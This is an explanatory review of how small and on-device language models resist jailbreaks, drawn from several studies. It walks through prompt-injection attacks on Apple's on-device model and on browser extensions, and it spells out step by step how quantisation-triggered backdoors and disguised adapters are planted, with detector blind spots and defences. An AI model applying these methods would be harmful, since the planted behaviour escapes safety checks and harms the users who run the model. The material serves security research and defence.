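Pal gave twelve models the same 400 harmful requests, first plain and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. The requests covered five areas, including cybercrime, fraud and misinformation. An automatic judge decided whether each reply did what the request asked. Pal ran the first six models in the table locally in 4-bit form and reached the other six through online services. "Unclear" is the share of replies to wrapped requests that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. Agreement is Cohen's κ between the judge and a person who re-checked a tenth of the replies, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

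| Model | Parameters | Plain | Wrapped | Log-odds shift | Unclear | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 | 31.1% | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 | 24.7% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 2.23 | 21.6% | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 | 17.4% | 0.80 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 | 9.2% | 0.85 |
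| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 | 12.3% | 0.83 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 | 5.8% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 | 1.4% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 2.01 | 0.8% | 0.90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | not public | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.03 | 1.0% | 0.89 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 1.73 | 0.6% | 0.91 |

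Within the Qwen2.5 family, the success rate of wrapped requests falls from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. For the Llama models, it falls from 65.6% at 1 billion to 53.8% at 3 billion and 17.4% at 70 billion. The models rank in almost the same order on plain requests, but the success rates are much lower, so testing only plain requests would badly underestimate the risk.

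Wrapping adds 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and 11 for the largest. This gap may overstate how much more sensitive small models are to templates, because they also started from a higher rate. Pal therefore compared odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrapping raised the rate from 11.8% to 70.8%, so the odds rose from 0.118 / 0.882 = 0.134 to 0.708 / 0.292 = 2.42. That is a factor of 18.1, and its natural logarithm is 2.90, the shift in the table. For Qwen2.5-72B, the odds rose from 0.018 to 0.144, a factor of 7.9 and a shift of 2.06.

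On this scale the models look much more alike. The shift averages 2.33 for the six local models and 2.00 for the six hosted ones, so most of the small models' disadvantage under templates was already present with plain requests. The raw percentages still matter more when choosing a model for a phone, since a model that complies with 71% of requests wrapped in a template is far easier to misuse than one that complies with 13%.

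### Judge error and other explanations for the gap

Errors by the judge may explain even the small difference in shifts. Qwen2.5-72B complied with 1.8% of plain requests, or about 7 in 400. If the judge wrongly counted 1% of harmless replies as harmful, about 4 of those 7 would be mistakes. When Pal recalculated the shifts using this error rate and a judge that catches 90% of real successes, the difference between the local and hosted averages fell from 0.33 to 0.03. Pal assumed both rates and did not measure them on these replies.

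The judge was also least reliable on the weakest models. Its agreement with the human checker was 0.91 for the most resistant models and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which often produced muddled replies that are hard to score. As a stress test, Pal subtracted each model's unclear replies from its successes, as if the judge had wrongly counted them all as successes. The average attack success rate was still about 40% for the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini, compared with about 16% for the hosted models.

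Pal concludes that the size effect remains after the subtraction, but nearly all of the trend among the small models disappears. Qwen2.5 ends up at 39.7% with 0.5 billion parameters and 38.9% with 7 billion, and Llama 3.2 at 40.9% with 1 billion and 36.4% with 3 billion. The remaining effect is mainly a gap between models that ran locally and models behind an online service, and these differ in more than size. The hosted services may have had their own filters. The local models also used different rules for choosing each word, and the large Llama model belongs to a different generation from the small ones.

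The 4-bit format is probably not the main cause. Wang and colleagues quantised Qwen2.5 models in three ways and found that attacks succeeded slightly less often afterwards. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, got a similar result with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Both studies used ordinary quantisation of ordinary models, so they don't cover models in which somebody has planted behaviour that quantisation releases. A tester would have to run the same model both locally and through a service to settle how much the way of running it matters, and Pal did not do this.

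### Exceptions to the size trend

Phi-3.5-mini is the clearest exception in Pal's table. It is only slightly larger than Llama-3.2-3B but complied with less than half as many wrapped requests. After the stress test, its rate was 16.2%, close to Llama-3.1-70B's 15.3%. Part of its lead may come from its settings, because it was set to always output the most likely next word, while most of the other local models sampled partly at random. Mixtral is an exception in the other direction, with a 41% attack success rate despite its 47 billion parameters. It uses only about 13 billion of them for each word, and it is the oldest model in the set.

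*HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of 33 language models against 18 attacks, found no link between size and robustness within six model families. Robustness differed widely between families, which suggests that it depends mainly on training data and methods. The models in these families had 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the result doesn't rule out lower robustness in much smaller models. *HarmBench* counted an attack as successful if the model tried to comply, even if the answer was wrong, which helps to separate a model's willingness to comply from its competence.

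Larger distilled DeepSeek models were easier to jailbreak. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that one attack's success rate rose from 36.9% to 52.8% as the models grew. Pal cites a similar rise, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion, for GCG, the attack that Howe and colleagues used on text classifiers.

These models learned from the reasoning of a large DeepSeek model, and the training examples apparently contained little about safety. Yi and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 5.9% of plain harmful requests before this kind of distillation and 47.4% after, with no change in size. Training examples that include reasoning about safety can prevent the damage. Wang and colleagues tested two distilled models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on such examples, and attacks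 succeeded on average 6.7% and 1.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for DeepSeek's own model of that size. A model that refused every request would score even better, so such results should be reported alongside a test on harmless requests.

### Surveys of small models

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest survey, testing 59 models (63 in an earlier version) of 135 million to 5 billion parameters with 12 attacks and 70 harmful questions. For 61% of the models, the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average. More than a third of the models complied with over half of the harmful requests when no jailbreak was used.

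Model size was almost unrelated to average attack success, with a rank correlation of +0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Larger models were somewhat more vulnerable to AutoDAN (+0.44), which evolves jailbreak templates by repeated mutation and selection. The two opposing effects were clearest for general knowledge, measured by a standard exam. More knowledgeable models complied less with plain requests (−0.71) but more under Crescendo (+0.54).

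Yi and colleagues tested 13 small models and three larger ones. They conclude that safety declines as models shrink, but in their results for the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, the smaller models were safer under jailbreaks. The table lists these families alongside StableLM 2, from Wang and colleagues' survey. The studies used different questions, attacks and judges, so only comparisons within a family are meaningful.

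| Model | Source | Plain requests | Average over attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Yi and colleagues | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Yi and colleagues | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Yi and colleagues | 7.9% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Yi and colleagues | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Yi and colleagues | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| StableLM 2, 1.6 billion | Wang and colleagues | 75.7% | 68.0% |
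| StableLM 2, 12 billion | Wang and colleagues | 18.6% | 51.4% |

The larger StableLM model was about four times better than the smaller one at refusing plain requests. Its advantage was much smaller across all attacks, and AutoDAN succeeded more often against it (85.7%) than against the smaller model (65.7%).

For Llama 3.2, both surveys contradict Pal. Wang and colleagues found average attack success rates of 29.1% against the 1-billion-parameter model and 39.3% against the 3-billion-parameter model. Yi and colleagues also found the larger model more vulnerable. Pal used only fixed templates, while both surveys included attacks that search for a prompt that works on the particular model. How the studies counted muddled replies may also matter, since the 1-billion-parameter model produced more of them.

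### The part played by chance

Most comparisons use one model of each size, and an experiment by Chang and colleagues shows why this is risky. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. They then safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders, producing 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

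Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates. The correlation fell to 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, and to 0.779 when the data also differed. The same pattern held for models with 150 and 300 million parameters. Overall failure rates depended more on the data, which accounted for 49% of the variation between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. All three estimates are uncertain. Some of the difference in performance between a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family may therefore be due to chance.

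A jailbreak that works on one device in a fleet will generally work on the rest. An attacker who moves to a different product loses only a little of this advantage. When two models differed only in safety training, the same template out of 91 was the most effective on both in 67% of pairs, but this fell to 27% when the models came from different pretraining runs. Even so, the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run.

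### Filters around hosted models and on devices

Companies that host language models seldom rely on refusal training alone. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes two places for a filter. A filter in front of the model checks only the prompt, so it can block a request before the model runs, but it can miss a harmful request that a template disguises. Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained as a filter, caught only 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts written for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A filter behind the model also checks the reply, which usually makes the harm easier to spot, but the provider must first pay to generate the whole reply.

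Cai and colleagues propose a defence that exploits the weakness of small models. Several tiny models draft replies to each prompt, and a filter checks the drafts before the large model starts. Jailbreaks written for a large model often work on small ones too, so a harmful draft suggests that the prompt may be a jailbreak. The method reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32% compared with a filter that checks only the prompt, although the benefit varied widely. It passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the ordinary filters.

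A provider that hosts its model can also trace requests and act against a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, which is much harder when the model runs offline. Limited memory is the other obstacle to defending a model on a device. A filter with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB at 4 bits, as much as a phone has available for the model itself. A filter with 1 billion parameters needs about 0.5 GB, which is more realistic. Wang and colleagues tested four defences light enough to run on a device, and applied them to all 59 models in their study.

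| Defence | How it works | Effect on attacks | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks prompts that contain a stretch of very improbable text | Almost stops GCG | Little effect on fluent jailbreaks |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | A small language model classifies the prompt | Roughly halves success for most attacks | Only a 2% reduction for one elaborate template |
| Retokenisation | Splits words into unusual pieces | Cuts success to about 20% for most attacks | Can garble harmless prompts |
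| Self-reminder | Adds an instruction to answer safely | Reduces success by 16% at most | Little effect on the weakest models |

In one case, retokenisation led a model to read "identity theft" as "identify the ft". The model gave a harmless answer, but it could misread a legitimate question about identity theft in the same way.

Yi and colleagues had far better results with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which reduced the success rates of two attacks on four small models to between 0% and 2%. But they used the same model to judge whether attacks had succeeded, so attacks it missed as a filter may also have been counted as failures. It is also larger than any of the small models it protected.

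### Models built into phones and browsers

Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, according to CyCraft's *A First Look*, and Apple opened it to outside app developers in 2025. The model sits between an input filter and an output filter, and RSAC, which runs a large security conference, knows of no way to prompt it without going through them. The system sends harder tasks to larger models in Apple's data centres, according to SecurityWeek.

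In *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, RSAC's researchers report getting past both filters and the refusal training of Apple's on-device model in 76 of 100 trials. They used prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model processes for someone else, in this case the phone's owner. The attacker may be able to do this by altering data that an app shares with the model. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people used vulnerable apps. It told Apple in October 2025, and Apple later strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, Fox News reports. The 76% success rate was measured before those updates.

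heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* attributes the attacks partly to Apple's use of weaker local models ahead of its larger cloud models. That is plausible, but a fair test would need the same attack on both. The result does show that a small model can have filters on both sides and still be open to attack.

Google's Chrome browser downloads a 4 GB model called Gemini Nano, which it uses to rephrase text, warn of scams and organise tabs, according to PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* advise developers to filter a model's output where possible. The risk grows when a developer lets the model act as well as write. Mint Security, a security firm, built two browser extensions in which Gemini Nano read each web page and could fill in forms,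 click on things and send web requests. The model's mistakes under attack changed the form of the compromise but did not protect the user. The extensions were deliberately minimal and are not part of Chrome, so the test is better evidence about the risk of giving a small model such powers than about Chrome's own features.

### Stronger defences and their costs

A developer can make a model's refusals more robust with adversarial training. *HarmBench* introduced a method called R2D2, which keeps a pool of jailbreak prompts, repeatedly improves them against the current model, and trains the model to refuse them. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way took 16 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards. The GCG attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against a Llama 2 model of the same size. On a test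 of conversation, the trained model scored 6.0 and a comparable model without R2D2 scored 6.5.

When Wang and colleagues applied R2D2 to three of the weaker small models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, average attack success fell from 58% to 10%. The training protected against attacks similar to the one it used, but Crescendo worked almost as well as before. Howe and colleagues found a similar problem in small text classifiers. R2D2 adds no work on the device because the training happens before release. As with any refusal training, the protection is stored in the model's weights, which memory faults can corrupt.

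*GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model's activations without changing its weights. During the model's usual single pass over the prompt, a classifier takes the last token's activations at one chosen layer and compares them with those of known harmless and harmful prompts. If they are more like the harmful ones, the system refuses before the model writes anything.

On Llama-2-7B, this defence stopped eight of nine jailbreak methods completely and let the ninth succeed 0.74% of the time. It added no tokens and took 0.43 seconds per prompt on average, while seven other defences took between 1.12 and 38 seconds. The slowest was SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each prompt. Another defence, which puts worked examples of refusal before the prompt, was almost as effective, letting no method succeed more than 5% of the time, but it added 805 tokens per prompt.

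The classifier itself requires data and storage. Mia and colleagues collected 94,320 prompts for it, including 52,000 harmless ones. It also has to store some of the training examples for comparison. Each example consists of 4,096 numbers for Llama-2-7B, so 10,000 examples would take about 160 MB at 32 bits per number. The timings were measured on data-centre hardware, and a phone would be slower.

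The near-perfect results also need a harder test, because the training prompts included examples of all nine jailbreak methods and Mia and colleagues left attackers who know about the classifier to future work. With activations from the first layer, the classifier caught every AutoDAN prompt but only about half of plain harmful requests, which suggests that it partly recognises the template rather than the harm in the request. With later layers, it caught up to 99.5% of plain harmful requests on Llama-2 but no more than 93.5% on Vicuna. The paper gives no clear figure for how often the classifier refuses harmless prompts. All three models tested had about 7 billion parameters and ran at 16 bits, so a phone maker would have to retrain and retest the classifier on a smaller or quantised model.

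## Hidden behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Quantising an ordinary language model seems to weaken its refusals only slightly, but an attacker who controls the model before quantisation can prepare it so that harmful behaviour appears when the weights are rounded.

An attacker takes an open language model, trains it further and publishes the result at full precision on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share models. The published model does well on benchmarks and refuses harmful requests, so it passes the usual checks. A user then downloads it and quantises it to fit a small device. The quantised copy inserts advertisements into its answers, writes insecure code or complies with requests that the published model refused.

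A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays hidden until a trigger activates it. The trigger is usually something in the input, such as a sticker in a picture. In this case it is quantisation, so the attacker never has to contact the device. Researchers demonstrated such backdoors in image classifiers in 2021, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended them to language models.

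The risk falls mainly on people who quantise other people's models. A company that quantises its own model and tests the result has checked the same file that its customers will run. Someone who downloads a stranger's model may have seen test results only for the full-precision version. As *AGENTQ* (2026) points out, common tools have made quantising to 4 or 8 bits a matter of one setting, so it is easy to forget that the result is a different model. The risk depends little on the number of parameters. A data centre that quantises a downloaded model takes the same risk, and a device with enough memory for the full-precision version avoids it. Edge models are more exposed because few of them can run without quantisation.

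### How rounding can hide a behaviour

Quantisation turns many different weights into the same stored number. With a step of 0.1, a device stores every weight from 0.25 up to 0.35 as 0.3. Anyone can therefore adjust a full-precision weight within that interval without changing the quantised model.

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request only if two of its weights add up to more than 0.65. An attacker who wants the model to comply only after quantisation publishes a full-precision version in which both weights are 0.34. They add up to 0.68, so this version refuses. When a user quantises it, each weight rounds to 0.3, the sum falls to 0.6, and the quantised model complies.

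Each weight in this example is only 0.04 away from its rounded value. But a real language model has billions of weights, and small shifts in many of them can add up to a large change in behaviour, just as tiny changes to many pixels do in an adversarial example. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two full-precision models can behave differently even if they become identical after quantisation. Testing one therefore doesn't establish how the other, or the quantised model they share, will behave.

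An attacker builds such a model in three stages. The attacker first trains the model on bad examples, so that it misbehaves at every precision. The attacker then calculates the interval within which each weight can move and still round to the same number. Finally, the attacker trains the full-precision model on good examples while keeping every weight within its interval. The full-precision model now behaves well, but quantising it still produces the same misbehaving model as after the first stage.

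### The attack on GGUF models

The 2024 attack worked on simple formats, in which the largest weight in each block sets the block's step size. An attacker who leaves that weight unchanged can calculate the other weights' intervals exactly. Many people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF, a more complicated family of formats used by llama.cpp and Ollama. Its most common data types, the k-quants, search for the step size that minimises rounding error across a block. Changing one weight can therefore change the step size, and with it the intervals of all the others.

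In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that this complexity does not protect users. They replaced the exact intervals with estimates based on each weight's rounding error. The estimates do not guarantee that every weight will round as before, but enough weights do for the planted behaviour to survive. The attack worked on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and on nine k-quant types with 2 to 6 bits per weight.

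The table gives results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the attacker prepared it for all nine types at once. Each column describes a separate attack. The first gives the share of code completions in which an automatic scanner found a security flaw, the second gives the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's, and the third gives the share of ordinary requests that the model refused.

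| Version | Insecure code | Inserted brand name | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 28.5% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Attacked, full precision | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Attacked, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 76.9% | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| Attacked, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 88.7% | 23.9% | 21.1% |
| Attacked, 3-bit (Q3_K_L) | 75.0% | 62.1% | 31.7% |
| Attacked, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 63.9% | 77.1% | 23.4% |
| Attacked, 5-bit (Q5_K_S) | 63.3% | 85.9% | 22.6% |
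| Attacked, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 69.2% | 55.9% | 23.5% |

Compared with full precision, quantisation increased insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points, insertions of the name by up to 85.0 and needless refusals by up to 30.1. A more precise format would have given users little protection, since the 6-bit version still wrote insecure code more than two-thirds of the time. At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so a user who compared the two would have had a reason to prefer the attacked one.

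In some models, compliance with harmful requests could also be hidden until quantisation. Egashira and colleagues modified the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to behave this way. At full precision, the attacked model complied with 4.3% of harmful requests, compared with 20.0% for the original. After quantisation to 4 bits, it complied with 92.0%. Safety tests at full precision would therefore have made the attacked model look safer than the original, although it was less safe once quantised.

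### Stronger planting

A planted behaviour weakens if the repair stage undoes too much of it. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, made it more durable by training on pairs of replies, whereas earlier attackers had mostly trained the model to produce one kind of reply at a time. The model learns to make the bad reply much more likely than the good one, and the repair stage then reverses this preference at full precision.

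Contrastive training was much more effective than the 2024 method for the subtler behaviours. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 in a common 4-bit format called NF4, the 2024 method produced an advertisement in 23% of answers and contrastive training in 69%. The rates for needless refusals were 25% and 73%. At full precision, the contrastively trained model showed neither behaviour. Across the four models in the study, the highest success rates were 92.4% for advertisements, 86.0% for needless refusals and 97.7% for compliance with harmful requests.

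The last figure is the least reliable, because Song and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was useless. The quantised Llama model that complied with harmful requests also scored only 34% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, while an ordinary quantised copy scored 50%. A user who ran that test on the quantised file might have noticed something was wrong. The study covers only the simple rounding formats, so it is unclear how much contrastive training would add to the attack on GGUF.

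### When the user picks a different format

An attacker who publishes a model seldom knows how users will quantise it, and whether a backdoor survives a change of format depends on where the new rounding boundaries fall. In the example with two weights of 0.34, a step of 0.08 would round each to 0.32. Their sum would be 0.64, still below 0.65, so the model would comply as the attacker intended. A step of 0.12 would round each to 0.36, for a sum of 0.72, and the model would refuse.

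Dardini and colleagues tested this on two models that translate English into Ukrainian, NLLB (about 1.3 billion parameters) and M2M100 (about 1.2 billion). They imagined a soldier using a translation model on a handheld device, and planted a tendency to swap the words for friend and enemy. At full precision, neither model swapped any of the terms. After quantisation, the worst-affected model swapped 85.0% of them. Such a swap could get somebody killed even if the rest of the translation was good.

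They then prepared both models for one 8-bit format and also quantised them to other formats. NLLB swapped 84.0% of the terms in the intended format and 46.3% in NF4, but only 5.1% in two other 4-bit formats. For M2M100, the rate fell from 86.4% in the intended format to 5.5% in NF4. Neither the number of bits nor the format alone therefore determines whether the backdoor survives, since NF4 preserved much of it in NLLB and almost none in M2M100. A political slant planted in two small language models disappeared in NF4.

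These exact figures may not hold up, because they come from single runs on synthetic military messages, and the 8-bit attack on NLLB swapped only 56.0% of the terms in another of the paper's experiments. Picking an unusual format looks like a useful precaution against an attacker who guessed the wrong format, but it is a poor one against an attacker who prepared for several, as Egashira and colleagues did.

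### Disguised adapters

Users who quantise only models from well-known developers can still be attacked through adapters, small add-on files that specialise a model for a task such as filtering content. People share adapters on the same sites as models. The usual type, LoRA, leaves the model's weights W unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA.

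Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments Only Requires a Disguised Adapter*, trained adapters that behave well on the full-precision model and badly on a quantised one. The attacker can't change the model's weights, so the adapter reacts to the rounding error instead of relying on the rounding intervals. This error is Q(W) − W, where W is the original weights and Q(W) is the quantised weights, and anybody can compute it in advance for a public model and a given quantisation method. The attacker trains the adapter to give the right answer when the error is absent and a chosen wrong answer when it is present.

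The attack targeted a content filter that should label certain requests unsafe, a classifier of financial news that should spot negative reports, and an assistant that should call a particular software function. At full precision, the disguised adapters gave the output the attacker wanted on at most 7.3% of the targeted inputs. A harmless adapter for the content filter made the same mistake equally often, so this rate would not have raised suspicion. On models quantised with the five 4-bit methods used in training, the rate rose to between 47.7% and 100%.

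The attack also worked with 4-bit toolkits that the attacker had not trained for, succeeding on 40% to 78% of the targeted inputs. At 8 bits it succeeded on only 12% to 16%, probably because the adapter reacts to rounding error, which is much smaller at 8 bits. A user with enough memory for an 8-bit model would therefore have been considerably safer from these adapters, though not from the altered models of Dardini and colleagues.

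### Backdoor detectors and quantised models

Most tools that inspect a model for backdoors are designed for a full-precision model in which the backdoor is already active. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, explain why these tools fail on backdoors that quantisation activates. The tools look for odd patterns in a model's activations, gradients or neurons, but before quantisation the backdoor is dormant and produces no such patterns.

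Running the detector after quantisation can still miss a backdoor. Pandey and Ye (2025) tested this in *Quantization Blindspots* with ordinary backdoors, which an attacker can plant through poisoned data or a poisoned contribution to joint training. They trained image classifiers to give one fixed answer whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of a picture. They then ran five detectors on two classifiers, one for everyday objects and one for traffic signs. At full precision, the detectors found the backdoor in 2 of 10 tests. At 8 bits they found it in none, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

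The result depends almost entirely on one detector, Neural Cleanse, because the other four failed at full precision. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to a given class. If one class needs an unusually small patch, that class is probably the backdoor's target. For the full-precision classifier of everyday objects, the target class needed a patch of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, the search returned 27.9 for all ten classes, so the target no longer stood out.

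Ten identical answers suggest that Neural Cleanse's search had broken down. The method follows gradients, which rounding can hide from a defender as well as from an attacker. The quantisation may also have been very light. Pandey and Ye used a PyTorch function that normally converts only fully connected layers, and their network has only one, at the end. Accuracy changed by no more than a tenth of a point. The experiment is good evidence that a detector can stop working on a quantised file without warning, but much weaker evidence that 8-bit models are inherently harder to inspect.

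Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantisation. That makes sense for an ordinary backdoor, but one that only quantisation activates would go undetected. A user who worries about both kinds needs to inspect the full-precision model and then test how the quantised one behaves.

Quantisation doesn't reliably remove ordinary backdoors either. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes backdoors that AI agents wrote directly into the weights of models that process pictures and text. In one content filter, the backdoor still worked every time at 8 and 4 bits. In several other filters, quantisation removed the backdoor but left the filter useless, for example by making it label everything safe.

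### Testing the file that will run

The most direct defence is to test the quantised model on the software that will run it. Dardini and colleagues note that this would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments. It needs no new technique, and users can rerun any tests they have already written for the full-precision model.

The tests have to cover the behaviour in question. A general translation quality score could miss a few swapped words that a list of sentences about friends and enemies would catch. Comparing the original and quantised models answer by answer also helps, because many new wrong answers of the same kind are suspicious even if the quantised model's average score is normal.

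Li and colleagues turned this into an audit for adapters. It groups test questions by their correct answer, runs them before and after quantisation, and rejects the adapter if too many correct answers in any group become wrong. The audit caught the disguised adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and wrongly rejected harmless ones in at most 4%. But it rejected an adapter only if at least 8 of the 60 answers in a group became wrong for the content filter, or more than half for the other two tasks. An attack on a topic that made up one question in twenty would change about 3 answers in 60 and pass.

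Some backdoors activate only if the model has been quantised and the input contains a trigger. Even after quantisation, the image classifiers that Yang and colleagues consider behave normally on clean pictures and misbehave only when the attacker's pattern appears, so testing the deployed file on ordinary pictures would not reveal the backdoor.

### Trusted releases

Instead of quantising a model themselves, users can download a version that its developer has already quantised and tested. The file that runs is then the same one that passed the checks, as long as the developer is honest and the user adds no adapter from elsewhere.

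A quantised file from a volunteer offers much less protection. Producing GGUF files takes more computation than simple rounding, and Egashira and colleagues point out that third parties often do it and upload the results. Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 such models when they wrote. A well-meaning volunteer who quantises a poisoned model will activate the backdoor and pass it on to everyone who downloads the file. The quantisation software also needs to be trustworthy. Yang and colleagues cite attacks that hide the backdoor in the tool, which can corrupt a clean model.

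### Noise and repair before deployment

A user who must quantise an untrusted model can first add a little random noise to its weights. The attacker's repair often leaves weights close to the edge of their intervals, where a small change can make them round differently. In the earlier example, both weights are 0.34 and the edge is at 0.35. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would move each weight over the edge about 31% of the time. Only one weight has to round to 0.4 to bring the sum to 0.7, so about half of all noisy copies would refuse the harmful request again.

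The noise must be strong enough to disable the backdoor without damaging the model. Egashira and colleagues found that a standard deviation of 0.001 suited one of their models, while a larger model needed only 0.0001 and began to lose ability at 0.001. They found these levels by trial and error, and a user who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't easily tell whether the noise has disabled it.

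*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared noise with newer defences on four models with about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Noise of 0.001 cut the average success rate of three attacks that use rounding intervals to below 6% for every combination of model, attack and behaviour except one, where it was 10.9%. With noise of 0.0001, up to 47.6% of attempts still succeeded.

Adding noise to the weights largely failed against an attack from May 2026 that works differently. The attacker inserts a few very large weights, which stretch the scale of their block until ordinary weights round to zero. In a format that stores whole numbers from −7 to 7, a block whose largest weight is 0.7 has a step of 0.1. Adding a single weight of 7 raises the step to 1, so every weight smaller than 0.5 in magnitude rounds to zero. Noise of 0.001 is too small to prevent this. In tests by Seo and colleagues, the attack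 succeeded 68.2% of the time without a defence and 58.7% with noise.

Yang and colleagues' method, QVec, uses a calculated shift instead of noise. It measures how far rounding would move each weight, then shifts the weight by a fraction α of that distance in the opposite direction before rounding. With α = 0.3, a weight of 0.34 that would round down by 0.04 moves up by 0.012 to 0.352, and then rounds to 0.4. QVec stopped most of the attacks based on rounding intervals in Seo and colleagues' comparison, but it lowered general-knowledge test scores by 5 to 11 points, and the large-weight attack still had a 65.6% success rate.

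Seo and colleagues' method, ReQOR, adds a correction alongside the quantised weights without changing them. It runs the quantised model on 50 harmless prompts, finds the directions in which rounding changes each layer's output most, and restores the full-precision result in those directions. This works because the attacker has already repaired the full-precision model, so it can serve as a guide to good behaviour. A small correction cut the large-weight attack's success rate to 6.9% and used about 3% more memory. The complete correction cut it to 0.3% but increased the average model size from 2.8 to 4.9 GB, which would cancel much of the benefit of quantising for a phone. Seo and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence and try to hide the rounding error on harmless prompts.

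## Copying a model from the device that runs it

A quantisation backdoor works only if the attacker reaches the model before its user does. After the finished model ships, attackers may also be able to copy its weights, because it is stored on hardware that anyone can buy.

### What possession gives an attacker

Someone who holds the weights can prepare white-box attacks on their own computer, with no query limit and no log for the maker to inspect. An adversarial example that fools the copy should also fool every device that runs the same model.

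An attacker can see only the answers of a hosted model. The attacker can train an imitation on them, as Huckelberry and colleagues did with a microcontroller, but the operator can limit the number of queries or add noise to the output. Researchers have recovered exact weights from answers alone, but Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that these methods work only on fairly small, simple networks that calculate at high precision, typically 64 bits per number. Hosting a model doesn't protect its weights if the developer also publishes them.

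Theft can also be expensive for the model's owner. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Mind Your Weight(s)* that a stolen model could save a thief millions of dollars in development costs and licence fees. An attacker who can unpack an app can also change the model inside it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeepPayload, a tool that planted a hidden trigger in the models of 54 of 116 Android apps without retraining the models.

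### Model files inside apps

Copying a model from an app can be as simple as unpacking the app's installation file. Android developers typically keep models in a folder with the app's other resources, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025). Nearly half of apps with deep learning use Google's TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), so an attacker who learns to read its format can read many models.

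In an early large survey, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 41% did not encrypt their models.

Encryption often failed as well, because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models on a phone they controlled and searched its memory for the decrypted copy. This simple method worked on about two-thirds of the apps they tested and recovered 18 different models used in 347 apps. It worked even on some models that their owners had encrypted several times, or whose surrounding code was encrypted too. Many of the copied models recognised faces, read bank cards or checked that a live person was in front of the camera, so an attacker who could fool them might get past an identity check.

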